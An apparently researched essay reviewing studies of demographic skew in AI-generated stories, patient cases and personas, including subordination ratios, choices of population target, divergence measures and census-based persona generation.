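Of the 75,000 unequal school stories, about 18% had Maria as the struggling student and 0.5% had her as the star. Amari, a mostly Black name, was the main exception to this pattern, and every star student named Amari came from Google's PaLM 2. In the workplace stories, there were no such exceptions among the common names. Priya, for instance, was the weaker character 490 times and never the stronger one.

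Shieh and colleagues summarise this with a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the weaker roles divided by its share of the stronger ones. They report that minority characters are up to thousands of times more likely to be subordinate, with the highest ratio, 1,308.6, for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Ratios this large occur when the denominator is close to zero. In a 2025 summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. One more star student named Juan would have halved that ratio, but readers would not have noticed a difference in the stories.

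The size of the ratio also depends on how the researchers count names. For Asian women at work, the median ratio across models is 3.75 when every name counts in proportion to its likelihood. When the researchers focus on more distinctively Asian names, Claude 2.0's ratio is 352.2. The pattern's consistency is a better summary. Across all combinations of model, type of scenario, gender and race, names from four minority groups appeared more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 cases, while White names did so in one of 30.

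Part of this may come from prompts that call only the stronger character American, as may also be true of the counts of foreign characters by Nguyen and colleagues. But a struggling student in an American school could just as well be named Sarah, a name the models gave to thousands of characters.

No single story is wrong to give a character a particular identity, but some of the stories are objectionable on their own because of what they do with that character. In one by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, her native language, until John tutors her in it. Shieh and colleagues call this an instance harm, which a single output can cause, as opposed to a distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. Stories about small groups also often repeated one plot. Of 13 Inuit characters, 12 were sick patients, and 18 of the 19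 Native Americans in stronger roles were teaching traditional hobbies such as making dreamcatchers.

### Asking people what is harmful

The researchers decided for themselves that these patterns were harmful. In StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues left that decision to their UK panel. Their tests had found 1,580 associations between attributes, such as one between agricultural work and illiteracy. About eight people rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype, and also said whether they thought it was common in real-world data. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and 15% of them met that threshold.

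The panel often rated an association harmful even when it believed the association was realistic. The link between farm work and illiteracy had the highest average harm rating, 4.62, and most raters believed it was common in reality. They also judged the links between non-binary people and the arts, and between low income and basic schooling, to be harmful and realistic. The link between low income and basic schooling appeared in all 23 models. They judged the link between Jewish people and business, finance or law to be harmful but not realistic.

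Individual ratings are noisy. City dwellers without children scored 4.29 for harm, higher than Jewish people in finance at 3.86. This ordering is implausible and probably reflects the small number of raters for each item. The raters also saw only the bare associations, not the stories, so the scores measure disapproval in the abstract. The story prompt asked for many details of the character's background, so stories written for ordinary requests would probably state fewer of these attributes.

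Roughly half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. The raters were 90% White and all lived in Britain, so they may not have recognised stereotypes familiar to readers of Hindi or Ukrainian. The count of harmful associations is therefore probably too low outside English.

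Le Jeune and colleagues also had the 23 models rate the same associations. The models' ratings broadly matched the panel's, with a rank correlation of 0.62. On average, the models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about income, religion, age and immigration as slightly less harmful. The gaps were small, between about 0.1 and 0.3 points, but they suggest that a developer using a model to screen stories would be less likely to catch stereotypes about income than about gender. Prompts that forbade stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the harmful associations, while prompts that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

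People can dispute whether a census or a panel is the right standard. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) uses a test that needs neither, requesting matched children's stories for a daughter and for a son. If nothing is known about the child's interests, changing "daughter" to "son" shouldn't systematically narrow the activities, abilities or roles in the stories. By this test, a pattern can be unfair even when each story is fine, since giving a girl a story about baking is unfair only if boys reliably get something else. The test works only when a request identifies the recipient, and most requests for a story about an engineer don't.

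### Do skewed stories change readers?

Shieh and colleagues say they didn't examine people's exposure to the stories. Their evidence of harm comes from older psychology experiments. In one, women studying mathematics, science or engineering watched a video of professionals in their field. Those who saw a gender imbalance reported less sense of belonging and less motivation than those who saw equal numbers of men and women, while the balance made no difference to men. In another, Asian American women answered a questionnaire that reminded them of either their race or their gender before they took a test, and their performance depended on which stereotype it brought to mind. Attempts to replicate experiments of the second type have had mixed results, and neither experiment used fiction.

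The best-known studies of skewed portrayals of jobs used image search. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) altered the share of women in search results for an occupation, and people's estimates of the real share moved slightly in the same direction. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed participants pictures of workers in unfamiliar occupations and found that the gender balance of the pictures affected whom participants imagined in the job and whom they would hire. Both studies were experiments, so they support a causal effect.

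It's less clear how far the effect carries over to text. Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had people look up occupations in either images or text, and the people who used images formed stronger gender associations. This suggests that stories may have a weaker effect than pictures. But a story that calls the engineer "she" throughout may have a stronger effect than ordinary text about a job, which often doesn't mention gender.

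Most research on generated text has studied questions other than the harm done by default characters. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), for instance, is an experiment on whether statements by ChatGPT that challenge stereotypes about women reduce social media users' implicit bias. Such statements are very different from a story in which the engineer happens to be called David.

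Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether reading many generated stories with a skewed cast changes what people believe about the world. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. One group could read thirty stories with a model's default engineers, another could read the same stories with a balanced cast, and both could then estimate what share of engineers are women. The claim that text defaults change readers' beliefs is plausible, but for now it rests on evidence from other media.

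### One story is trivial, and anyone can edit it

A sceptic can accept all these counts and still doubt that they matter, because no user receives 75,000 stories. A parent who asks for a bedtime story gets only one, and can ask for another if it has the wrong sort of hero.

A default might do harm because the same person sees many stories that follow it. A child who heard one generated love story a week for ten years would hear about 520, and at Gillespie's rate two or three would feature a same-sex couple. The usual answer is that models write a large number of stories, and Shieh and colleagues cite an analysis in which creative writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, at 21% of conversations. But the number of stories doesn't explain the harm by itself, because stories that each have no effect would also have no effect in total.

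The other possibility is that everyone gets the same skew. Novelists differ in their habits, so someone who reads widely will come across some variety, but everyone who uses the same chatbot draws on one set of habits. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much, since many of the harmful associations that Le Jeune and colleagues found recur across companies. This seems the stronger version of the reply, because a model's default really does differ from an individual author's bias in this way.

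Gillespie accepts that users can override the default. The tools wrote a love story about two men every time they were asked for one. But this only helps people who already want such a story. Gillespie argues that indifferent or hostile readers also need to meet these characters, and those readers will never request them. Many users also accept the default, especially when it is so familiar that they don't notice a choice. People say "gay wedding" but not "straight wedding", and a user who requests a wedding story and gets a bride and groom has little reason to suspect a default.

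Gillespie's visibility argument is harder to apply to private stories. Television gives a group public recognition partly because viewers know that others are watching, and a story that one person reads once and deletes can't give that kind of recognition. Privacy also hides any skew, because outsiders can't count the characters in other people's chats the way researchers can count those in a season of television. The argument is strongest when generated text reaches a shared audience, such as when a publisher uses a model to draft a children's book or a school gives every pupil the same generated worksheet.

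## Should characters mirror a real population, and which one?

Calling a model's characters skewed assumes some idea of what an unskewed cast would look like, and the size of the skew depends on that idea. Zheng and colleagues prompted each of six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to create a CEO in the United States 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of each model's CEOs were women. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. Under an *equal-category target*, which gives every group the same share whatever its size, 50.0% of the CEOs would be women.

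Every model's share of women among CEOs is above all three figures, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 50%, 23 or more women out of 30 would turn up only about once in 400 attempts. The choice of figure changes only the size of the excess for CEOs, but for other jobs it can determine whether a model has too many women or too few. A model that made 40% of its engineers women would have too many compared with the workforce, where women are 15% of engineers, and too few compared with the resident population.

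"Mirroring" a population is also ambiguous. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) note that "representative" can mean typical of a population, matching it in proportion, or covering its variety. The typical American CEO is a man, so a model that always wrote the typical CEO would never make one a woman. As a policy for models, mirroring means matching in proportion, so that each group's share of the characters equals its share of some chosen population.

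### Four decisions behind a target

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between a reference, which describes a population, and a target, which specifies what a model's outputs should look like. A labour statistic is only a reference. Turning it into a target takes four decisions, which they call commitments, and each depends on the ones before it.

The evaluator first decides what the target applies to. Zheng and colleagues apply it to the mix of identities among main characters over many requests, counting each output as one character. They also assume an ordinary purpose, inventing someone in the present-day world.

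The evaluator next has to decide whose representation counts. For a CEO in the United States, the possible groups include all residents and all people who run companies there. The evaluator has to explain why it matters, for this purpose, whether members of the chosen group appear in stories. Having accurate data on the group isn't a sufficient reason to choose it.

The evaluator then decides how much each person in the population should affect the mix of characters. Everyone might have equal weight, or members of some groups might have more.

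The last decision is how to measure the population, which requires finding a data source and matching its categories to the words in the stories. Because of this requirement, Zheng and colleagues could compare race in only five of their 12 countries (strictly, 11 countries plus England and Wales) and sexual orientation in only six. For gender, they compared the women and men in the stories with official counts of female and male residents, while accepting that gender and recorded sex are different things.

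### Residents or current job holders

A prompt for a story about a CEO in the United States names a society and a role within it. Zheng and colleagues read the place as identifying the people the stories represent, and the role as describing what the character does. In their view, anyone who treats members of a group living in the country as incompatible with the role must justify doing so. They present this as a premise that others may reject, since the words "in the United States" don't prove it.

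They don't accept the current make-up of chief executives on the same terms, because it results from a long process. They adapt a model of that process from Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020). In this model, people are born with some potential, and upbringing, schooling and opportunity turn it into actual abilities. Employers measure those abilities imperfectly and then decide whom to appoint. Differences between groups can arise at any stage, including the earliest, where Hertweck and colleagues call them "life's bias". For example, if people routinely act on gender stereotypes, men and women with equal potential may end up with different abilities.

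The 33% figure combines the effects of freely chosen careers and discrimination without separating them, so a developer who adopts it as a target adopts both. Zheng and colleagues don't rule out such a target, but they ask for a reason. If the stated aim is to match the workforce, as when a user wants a realistic simulated staff, the workforce figure is the right one.

Residence has a history too, as they acknowledge, because borders, migration and citizenship rules determine who lives in a country. Their point is that people belong to the public of a country without first having to obtain the job. (Immigrants may have had to get past a border officer, so the contrast isn't perfect.)

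### From equal people to population shares

Admitting residents doesn't yet produce a percentage. Suppose a country has N residents and each has the same weight, w. A group with n members then has a total weight of nw, and its share of the characters is

nw / Nw = n / N

The target is the group's share of the population. The formula doesn't include the job, so the target for American women is 49.8% whether the characters are CEOs, nurses or cleaners. The derivation assumes that everyone counts equally, that each resident belongs to exactly one category and that the job gives no reason to weight people differently.

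The assumption about jobs works reasonably well for the six jobs and the attributes in the study, but it would fail elsewhere. Residents include children, so applying the same rule to age would make some CEOs children. Applying it to religion would make many rabbis Christian. A developer would need a narrower population for these cases, such as working-age adults for CEOs and Jewish residents for rabbis.

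An equal-category target gives every group the same share of characters, however many people belong to it. For gender in the United States, the result barely differs from the real population, but for religion in India it differs greatly. The data that Zheng and colleagues use have seven religious categories, so each would get 14.3% of the characters. Jewish characters would be as common as Hindu ones, in a country where 79% of people are Hindu and the Jewish share rounds to zero.

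Giving each ethnic category an equal share of characters also makes the result depend on how statisticians define the categories. The census for England and Wales has five broad categories, one of which is Asian, so 20% of characters there would be Asian, compared with about 9% of the population. Canada's classification has 13 categories, seven of them Asian (South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, West Asian, Korean and Japanese), so 54% of characters there would be Asian, compared with about 17% of the population. If Canada merged those seven categories into one, the equal share would drop from 54% to 14%, while a target based on population would stay at 17%.

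Giving each category an equal share addresses a weakness of population shares, which can leave small groups almost invisible. Muslims are about 1.2% of US residents in these data, so on average fewer than one in 80 American stories would have a Muslim main character. A guaranteed minimum share might help, but its designer would have to decide which groups qualify, how much each gets and whose share shrinks to make room. Targets that deliberately compensate for past exclusion require the same decisions.

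### Measuring the distance from a target

To compare outputs with a target, Zheng and colleagues use *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. If P is the model's output, Q is the target and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

where H is Shannon entropy, the measure of spread that the occupational audit used.

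If a model makes every CEO a woman, its divergence is about 0.31 from a target of 50% women and about 0.46 from a target of 33%. The divergence is the entropy of the average of output and target, minus half the entropy of each. The all-female output has an entropy of 0, so only half the target's entropy is subtracted. With the 50% target, the average is 75% women and the divergence is 0.811 − 0.5. With the 33% target, the average is 66.5% women and the divergence is 0.920 − 0.457.

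The same formula gives these scores for some other hypothetical outputs:

| Model's characters | Against an even split | Against current job holders |
|---|---|---|
| Every CEO a woman | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 77% of CEOs women | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Every CEO a man | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Every engineer a woman | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Every engineer a man | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a danger in using this measure with a workforce target. A model that never wrote a woman engineer would score 0.08, which looks like a close match, even though it had left out the 15% of engineers who are women. Anyone who scores models this way should also check whether each group appears at all.

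### What the benchmark found

The full benchmark, AP-Bench, contains 51,840 outputs from the six models. It covers 12 countries, six jobs (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner) and two formats, with 30 outputs for every combination. Half the prompts required the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and the rest didn't mention identity.

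The headline score uses only the prompts that required these statements. It averages the divergence from resident shares for race, religion and sexual orientation, but not gender. Scores ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. A model that sampled exactly from the resident shares would have scored about 0.03 because of chance variation, so chance alone does not explain scores this high.

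However, these scores are weak evidence about ordinary stories, which seldom state a character's race, religion or orientation. The requirement to state them seems to have strongly affected what the models chose. For sexual orientation, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.933 against targets in which at least 94% of people are straight. A model that made every American character straight would score about 0.03, and one that made every character gay or lesbian would score about 0.93, so hardly any of Claude's characters can have been straight. One possible reason is that writers rarely mention a character's orientation unless the character isn't straight, so a model that has to mention orientation makes the character something other than straight.

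A separate experiment with 6,480 character sketches of nurses, engineers and CEOs supports this caution. Without any instruction about identity, 79% of Gemini's characters were women. Requiring Gemini to state the character's gender, and nothing else, lowered that share to 48%. The same requirement raised Qwen's share from 57% to 79%.

Gender is the only attribute that models stated often enough without instruction to be worth scoring. On those uninstructed prompts, divergence from resident shares ranged from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT-5.6. Since a cast of a single gender scores about 0.31, GPT-5.6 must have given nearly every character the same gender within most combinations of job and country. The occupational audit found this modal choice in older models.

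Zheng and colleagues then rescored the headline outputs against equal-category targets. Every model's average score improved slightly, by 0.04 to 0.07, because much larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out. The score for a single combination of country, job and format moved by 0.279 to 0.355 on average, depending on the model. For example, if a model made every American character gay or lesbian, switching to equal categories would improve its score from 0.93 to 0.55, but if it made every Indian character Hindu, the switch would worsen its score from 0.11 to 0.69.

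Smaller changes to the target also affect the ranking. When the target moved only a fifth of the way from population shares to equal shares, Llama 4 overtook Kimi K3 and Qwen overtook Claude. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which target is chosen. A good score wouldn't establish fairness either, since a model could match every population share and still portray all its Hispanic CEOs as criminals.

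For American stories whose prompts didn't mention identity, using workforce shares instead of resident shares as the target made every model's average gender score slightly worse, by 0.03 to 0.06. Scores for individual jobs changed more, by about 0.14 to 0.17 on average. An all-female set of nurses scores much better against workforce shares than against resident shares, while an all-female set of engineers scores much worse.

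### The case for occupational base rates

Accuracy is a good argument for matching characters to real workforce shares. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) note that computer scientists usually treat any departure from a 50-50 split as bias, while psychologists regard a match with the real world as accurate. They argue that models that fail to reflect reality are likely to mislead people. When they tested how models associate gender with jobs, Llama and Qwen models showed no bias measured against an even split, but notable bias relative to US labour statistics.

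Evidence about readers can support the same view. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found in experiments that image search results shifted people's estimates of the share of women in a job by about 7% on average, and that those estimates had been fairly accurate to begin with. Critics of male defaults cite this study, but the same reasoning applies to female defaults. If stories work like pictures, regularly making fictional CEOs women would lead readers to think that women had got much further in business than they have. People campaigning for more women executives have good reason to want the public to know the real figure.

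A target based on residents can also make scenes unrealistic, because it ignores the fact that carpenters are mainly men and nurses mainly women. Most readers know this, and if half the carpenters on a building site were women, many would think the scene was set in some other society.

A user who notices that nearly all the CEOs a model writes about are women may reasonably wonder who decided this and why, and may suspect a hidden agenda. A developer that follows published labour statistics can point to a number that it didn't invent and that anyone can check.

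Following base rates would also improve on much of what models do now. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) found that models matched neither real proportions nor an equal split, and tended to exaggerate the real skew in an occupation. Sampling in proportion to the workforce would at least keep some women engineers, who disappear when a model always picks the most likely gender.

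### Which statistic, and who picks it

Realism is a better reason to mirror the workforce within a crowd scene than across separate stories. When 15% of engineers are women, a story about one woman engineer is still realistic, and its reader can't see the model's other stories. But if a novel has 20 carpenters on one site, the reader sees the whole group at once.

Using labour statistics isn't neutral, because a developer still has to choose which figure to use. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, needed a figure for "scientist" and used a broad official category that is 48% female. Within that category, women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. A story about a scientist at a telescope should presumably use a different figure from one about a scientist in a clinic.

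"CEO" has the same problem. In the data cited by *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, women are 26.8% of US hospital CEOs but 33.0% of chief executives generally. The figures also change over time. *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) cites an older study in which women were 27% of American CEOs, and a model trained to match that figure would now be out of date.

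Labour statistics can still be useful, but the way to deal with a suspected agenda is to publish the target, whatever it is. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) presents a system along these lines for image generators. The user chooses an even split, national statistics, global statistics or some other mix. A language model looks up the figures where necessary, and the system records the target with its sources so that anyone can compare it with the images.

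Nizam and Davis's system doesn't settle which target is right, and they don't claim it does. It also shows how hard it is to find a neutral option. When a user requests "demographically neutral" images, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types, which is itself an equal-category target. Still, a user who can see and change the target has much less reason to suspect a hidden one. Sean Munson, who co-wrote the image-search study, made a similar point in the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), where he hoped designers would at least make "conscious choices" about such effects.

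### Does mirroring the workforce make exclusion look natural?

The main moral objection to using workforce shares is that they reflect past exclusion, so stories about the present would repeat it. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) argues that AI tools should help shape a fairer future instead of reflecting today's inequalities. If most fictional engineers are men, girls may conclude that engineering isn't for them, fewer may study it, and later statistics will seem to confirm the stories.

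Some experimental evidence suggests that balanced depictions can reduce bias, though it comes from pictures. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants saw six generated images of people in one profession, such as chefs or journalists. Some participants saw only men, and others saw sets that were half women. People who saw the balanced sets showed less bias than people who saw no images.

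But neither group saw a set that matched the workforce. Women are 23% of real chefs, so a proportional set of six would include one or two women. The experiment is therefore evidence for balanced images, but it does not show how much worse a proportional set would have been.

A defender of base rates can also reply that describing a situation doesn't endorse it, a point Zheng and colleagues concede about workforce targets. Portraying a profession in which half the engineers are women might even hide the exclusion that the objection is about, because readers could conclude that the problem had already been fixed.

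That reply works better for journalism than for bedtime stories. A child who hears a story about an engineer called David doesn't learn why there are so few women in engineering, or that the model chose him to match a labour survey. The case for using workforce shares is strong when a request is about the workforce, but weak for an ordinary story, because the user asked for a character and expressed no interest in who currently holds the job.

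### Is the named country the right public?

Mirroring residents rather than job holders still assumes that the residents of the named country are the right population to mirror, but many prompts don't name a country. Every prompt in AP-Bench specified a place, whereas "Write a short story about an engineer" does not. The choice of country can make a large difference, since Muslims are about 1% of residents in the United States and 56% in Nigeria. World population is one possible fallback, and Nizam and Davis used global statistics by default in their experiments, but a story that mirrors the whole world may not suit any particular setting.

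A story's intended readers are a serious alternative to the residents of its setting as the population to mirror. Suppose a teacher in Lagos requests a story about a doctor in England for a class of Nigerian children. The population of England and Wales is 82% White and 4% Black, so mirroring residents would usually produce a White doctor. Yet much of the argument about representational harm, including Gillespie's argument about visibility, concerns what readers learn about who belongs. By that reasoning, the children matter at least as much as the residents of England, who will never see the story. Zheng and colleagues list the audience as a possible public but don't assess whether characters should mirror it, because their prompts didn't specify an audience.

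The prompt's language should matter less once the prompt states a place, because the population of Canada is the same whether a user writes in English or French. But language still affects the output. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of English and Chinese prompts, the characters diverged by 0.13 on average and by as much as 0.70 for some combinations. If the target is the residents of a named country, differences like these are errors. When the prompt names no place, language is a reasonable clue to the setting, though a poor one for English, Spanish or Arabic, which people speak in many countries.

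Genre can remove the real population altogether. A fantasy kingdom has no census, and neither does a space station. A writer could follow the conventions of the genre instead, but that means mirroring earlier portrayals, which have skews of their own. *Gender bias in machine learning* compared 43,368 texts with official labour statistics and found that clerical support workers, who are mostly women in reality, appeared disproportionately as men. The odds of a male reference were about 11 times what the workforce would predict. Zheng and colleagues point out that adopting past portrayals as a target would commit a model to repeating them, which needs its own defence. (Historical settings raise a separate problem, because there the facts of the period constrain the cast.)

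National shares may be wrong for a story set in one part of a country. A group can be a small minority nationally but the majority in one region, so a story set in a named town should use the town's shares if the data exist. A request can also involve several populations, as with a story set in Cairo, written in French, for readers in Montreal. Zheng and colleagues offer no general rule for combining them. The setting is the simplest choice because the user has stated it, but a developer who cares mainly about what readers learn from stories has good reason to give Montreal's population some weight.

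## Do teaching examples and research personas need stricter rules than stories?

The choice of population matters most when readers take a model's invented people as evidence about real ones. Someone who reads a story about a man with heart failure learns what happens to him, but a medical student who works through forty generated cases also forms an idea of who gets the disease. Similarly, a designer who reads a hundred customer profiles forms an idea of who the customers are. Both ideas could be badly wrong even if every patient and customer is believable. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat a request to simulate a population differently from a request for an ordinary story.

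Skewed defaults are also easier to notice in teaching examples, because most users see only one story, while a teacher who requests forty cases can count how often each group appears.

### Generated patients

The best-known test of generated patients used GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now well out of date. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked it for short case presentations of 18 diseases. They ran each of ten wordings 100 times, for a total of 1,000 patients per disease, and compared the results with published US figures.

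Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 described with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Among patients whose gender GPT-4 stated, women were 97% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. All three diseases follow these patterns in reality, but much less strongly. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer and COVID-19, GPT-4 mostly described men.

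Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, adapted the same prompts for 15 heart and circulatory conditions and reported the real shares alongside the generated ones:

| Condition | Model | Men among generated patients | Men among real US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
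| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% |

GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The later GPT-4o did so for 11, by an average of 19 points, and produced too many women for the other four. Exaggeration of a real majority can't explain the heart failure result, because heart failure patients are almost evenly split between men and women. Krieger and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause, since women have historically been underrepresented in writing and data about heart disease.

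Models that reason at length before answering did no better. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 18-disease test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generating 36,000 cases. For the median disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 points for GPT-4. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 diseases for o3-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so these results may not apply to the models of late 2026.

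### "More common in" is not "most patients are"

Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of the cases. It justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" and didn't refer to any actual figures. That is a small sample, but it suggests a specific mistake, which is to treat a group's higher rate of a disease as if it were the group's share of the patients. The two are related as follows:

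group's share of patients = (rate in the group × size of the group) / total number of patients

US health-care records from 2009 to 2013 put the prevalence of sarcoidosis at about 141 per 100,000 Black people and 50 per 100,000 White people. At those rates, only about two in five sarcoidosis patients would be Black in a population with four White people for every Black person, a ratio that slightly overstates the Black share of the United States. For 97% of the patients to be Black, the disease would have to be over 100 times as common among Black people as among White people, rather than nearly three times.

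Choosing a patient from the group at highest risk is reasonable for a single case, but doing it routinely is misleading. At GPT-4's rate, a class that studied 20 cases of sarcoidosis would have about an even chance of seeing only Black patients. Yet *Sarcoidosis in America* (Baughman, Field and colleagues, 2016), the source of the GPT-4 study's real-world figures for the disease, found it in all four major ethnic groups examined.

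None of these studies tested whether generated cases change how students diagnose people. But the risk is more direct than with fiction, because teaching cases are partly meant to show students which patients tend to have which diseases.

Developers can also train medical software on synthetic records. In a 2025 test of seven models that generated health records for 20 diseases, *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* found racial skews in all seven. The vast majority generated too many Black patients with HIV, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia.

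### When a patient's identity is a clue

A demographic detail is diagnostic if changing it changes the right answer. For example, lower abdominal pain can be caused by an ectopic pregnancy in a woman but not in a man. Zack and colleagues excluded such cases from a second experiment, in which GPT-4 diagnosed patients. They chose cases where the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for everyone, then varied only the patient's race and gender.

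One of the cases was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, whose correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. The rest of the time it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Nothing else in the case had changed, so GPT-4 relied on a racial stereotype rather than clinical evidence. A set of generated cases that repeatedly showed Black and Hispanic men with sexually transmitted infections would train students to rely on the same stereotype.

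Ancestry in sarcoidosis falls between these examples because it affects how likely the disease is but doesn't determine the diagnosis. A case can reasonably mention ancestry if the set also includes enough sarcoidosis patients of other ancestries that students don't think the diagnosis requires a particular one.

If a group makes up 3% of a disease's patients, a set of 20 cases sampled in proportion will leave the group out more than half the time, and students need to recognise the disease in those patients too. A teacher could deliberately include more of them and state the real proportions next to the cases. This seems better than a strictly proportional set, because students learn to recognise the disease in the group without being misled about its share of patients.

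Wording the request more carefully didn't reliably help with GPT-4. Telling it to consider how common the disease is in each group had little effect. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. This is *overcorrection*, in which a measure against skewed defaults creates a new skew. Mentioning Canada or Norway produced more White patients for most diseases, although Canada is more racially diverse than the United States.

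All ten prompts explicitly asked for demographic details, which are standard in case presentations. *Coding Inequity* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Zack, Lehman and colleagues, also reports results without that request. The racial skews were similar, but many more patients had no stated race. Leaving race out is probably right for a sore throat case, since the student doesn't need the information.

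### Personas made from personality answers

Personas for design and social research raise the same issue more directly, because the user often wants only a sample of people. Companies use them to try out products, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. The occupational audit described earlier covered personas that start from a job, while *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) started from information that reveals far less about who a person is.

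They gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person tends to stay in the background on social occasions. The models then had to describe the person, including age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, politics, occupation and location. There were 826 completed questionnaires, and the researchers generated ten full sets of personas with each model. These are the averages:

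| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | under 1% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | under 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All five models worked from the same questionnaire answers, so the differences between the rows come from the models. GPT-4o had written those answers for an earlier study, playing people modelled on a real group of 655 women and 171 men aged about 19. Hardly any of that could be worked out from the answers. The five models' personas were around 30 on average and mostly lived in large American cities, and none were Muslim or Jewish.

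GPT-4o's 29% is far above the non-binary share of any national population. This may be because GPT-4o wrote "non-binary" where a story would have left gender open, though the study didn't test this. However, 99% of GPT-4o's personas were White, and the share who were LGBTQ+ was almost identical to the share who were non-binary, which suggests that nearly all of the men and women were straight. A designer who noticed the unusual gender mix might wrongly assume that the set was diverse in other ways as well.

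More worryingly, Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give each person the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The non-binary share rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the researchers know of no evidence that links this trait to being LGBTQ+. Llama 3.1 70B instead made 94% of the personas men. If a company used such a set to test how a support chatbot handles hostile customers, nearly all the hostile customers might be non-binary. Even if each group's total across the company's whole customer base were realistic, the association between being non-binary and being hostile would remain.

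### Drawing attributes together

The usual remedy is to stop the language model from choosing demographics. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA built Nemotron-Personas-USA, a set of one million personas. Statistical software first draws each person's attributes from probabilities based on US Census Bureau tables and data on names. A language model then writes the profile around those attributes. When NVIDIA had a language model do the whole job, the model failed to reproduce even the country's age distribution. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) splits the work the same way.

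Such a set can match the census in two different senses. Suppose a town has 1,000 workers, half of them women. It has 100 nurses, of whom 90 are women, and 100 carpenters, of whom three are women. Software could draw each persona's sex and job separately, using the correct total for each:

P(woman and carpenter) = P(woman) × P(carpenter) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

In a set of 1,000 personas that gives about 50 women carpenters, along with 50 women nurses. The totals for women, nurses and carpenters are all correct, but the set describes a town that doesn't exist. Drawing the attributes jointly means using the share of women within each job:

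P(woman and carpenter) = P(carpenter) × P(woman given carpenter) = 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003

That gives three women carpenters, as in the real town.

Census-based sets can get the totals right and still fail on the combinations. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, checked NVIDIA's Korean set, also a million personas, against official statistics. The overall split between men and women was within a tenth of a percentage point. The split within occupations was much less accurate:

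| Occupation group | Women in the persona set | Women in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 40% | 19% |
| Craft workers | 25% | 11% |
| Machine operators | 29% | 10% |
| Clerical workers | 41% | 53% |

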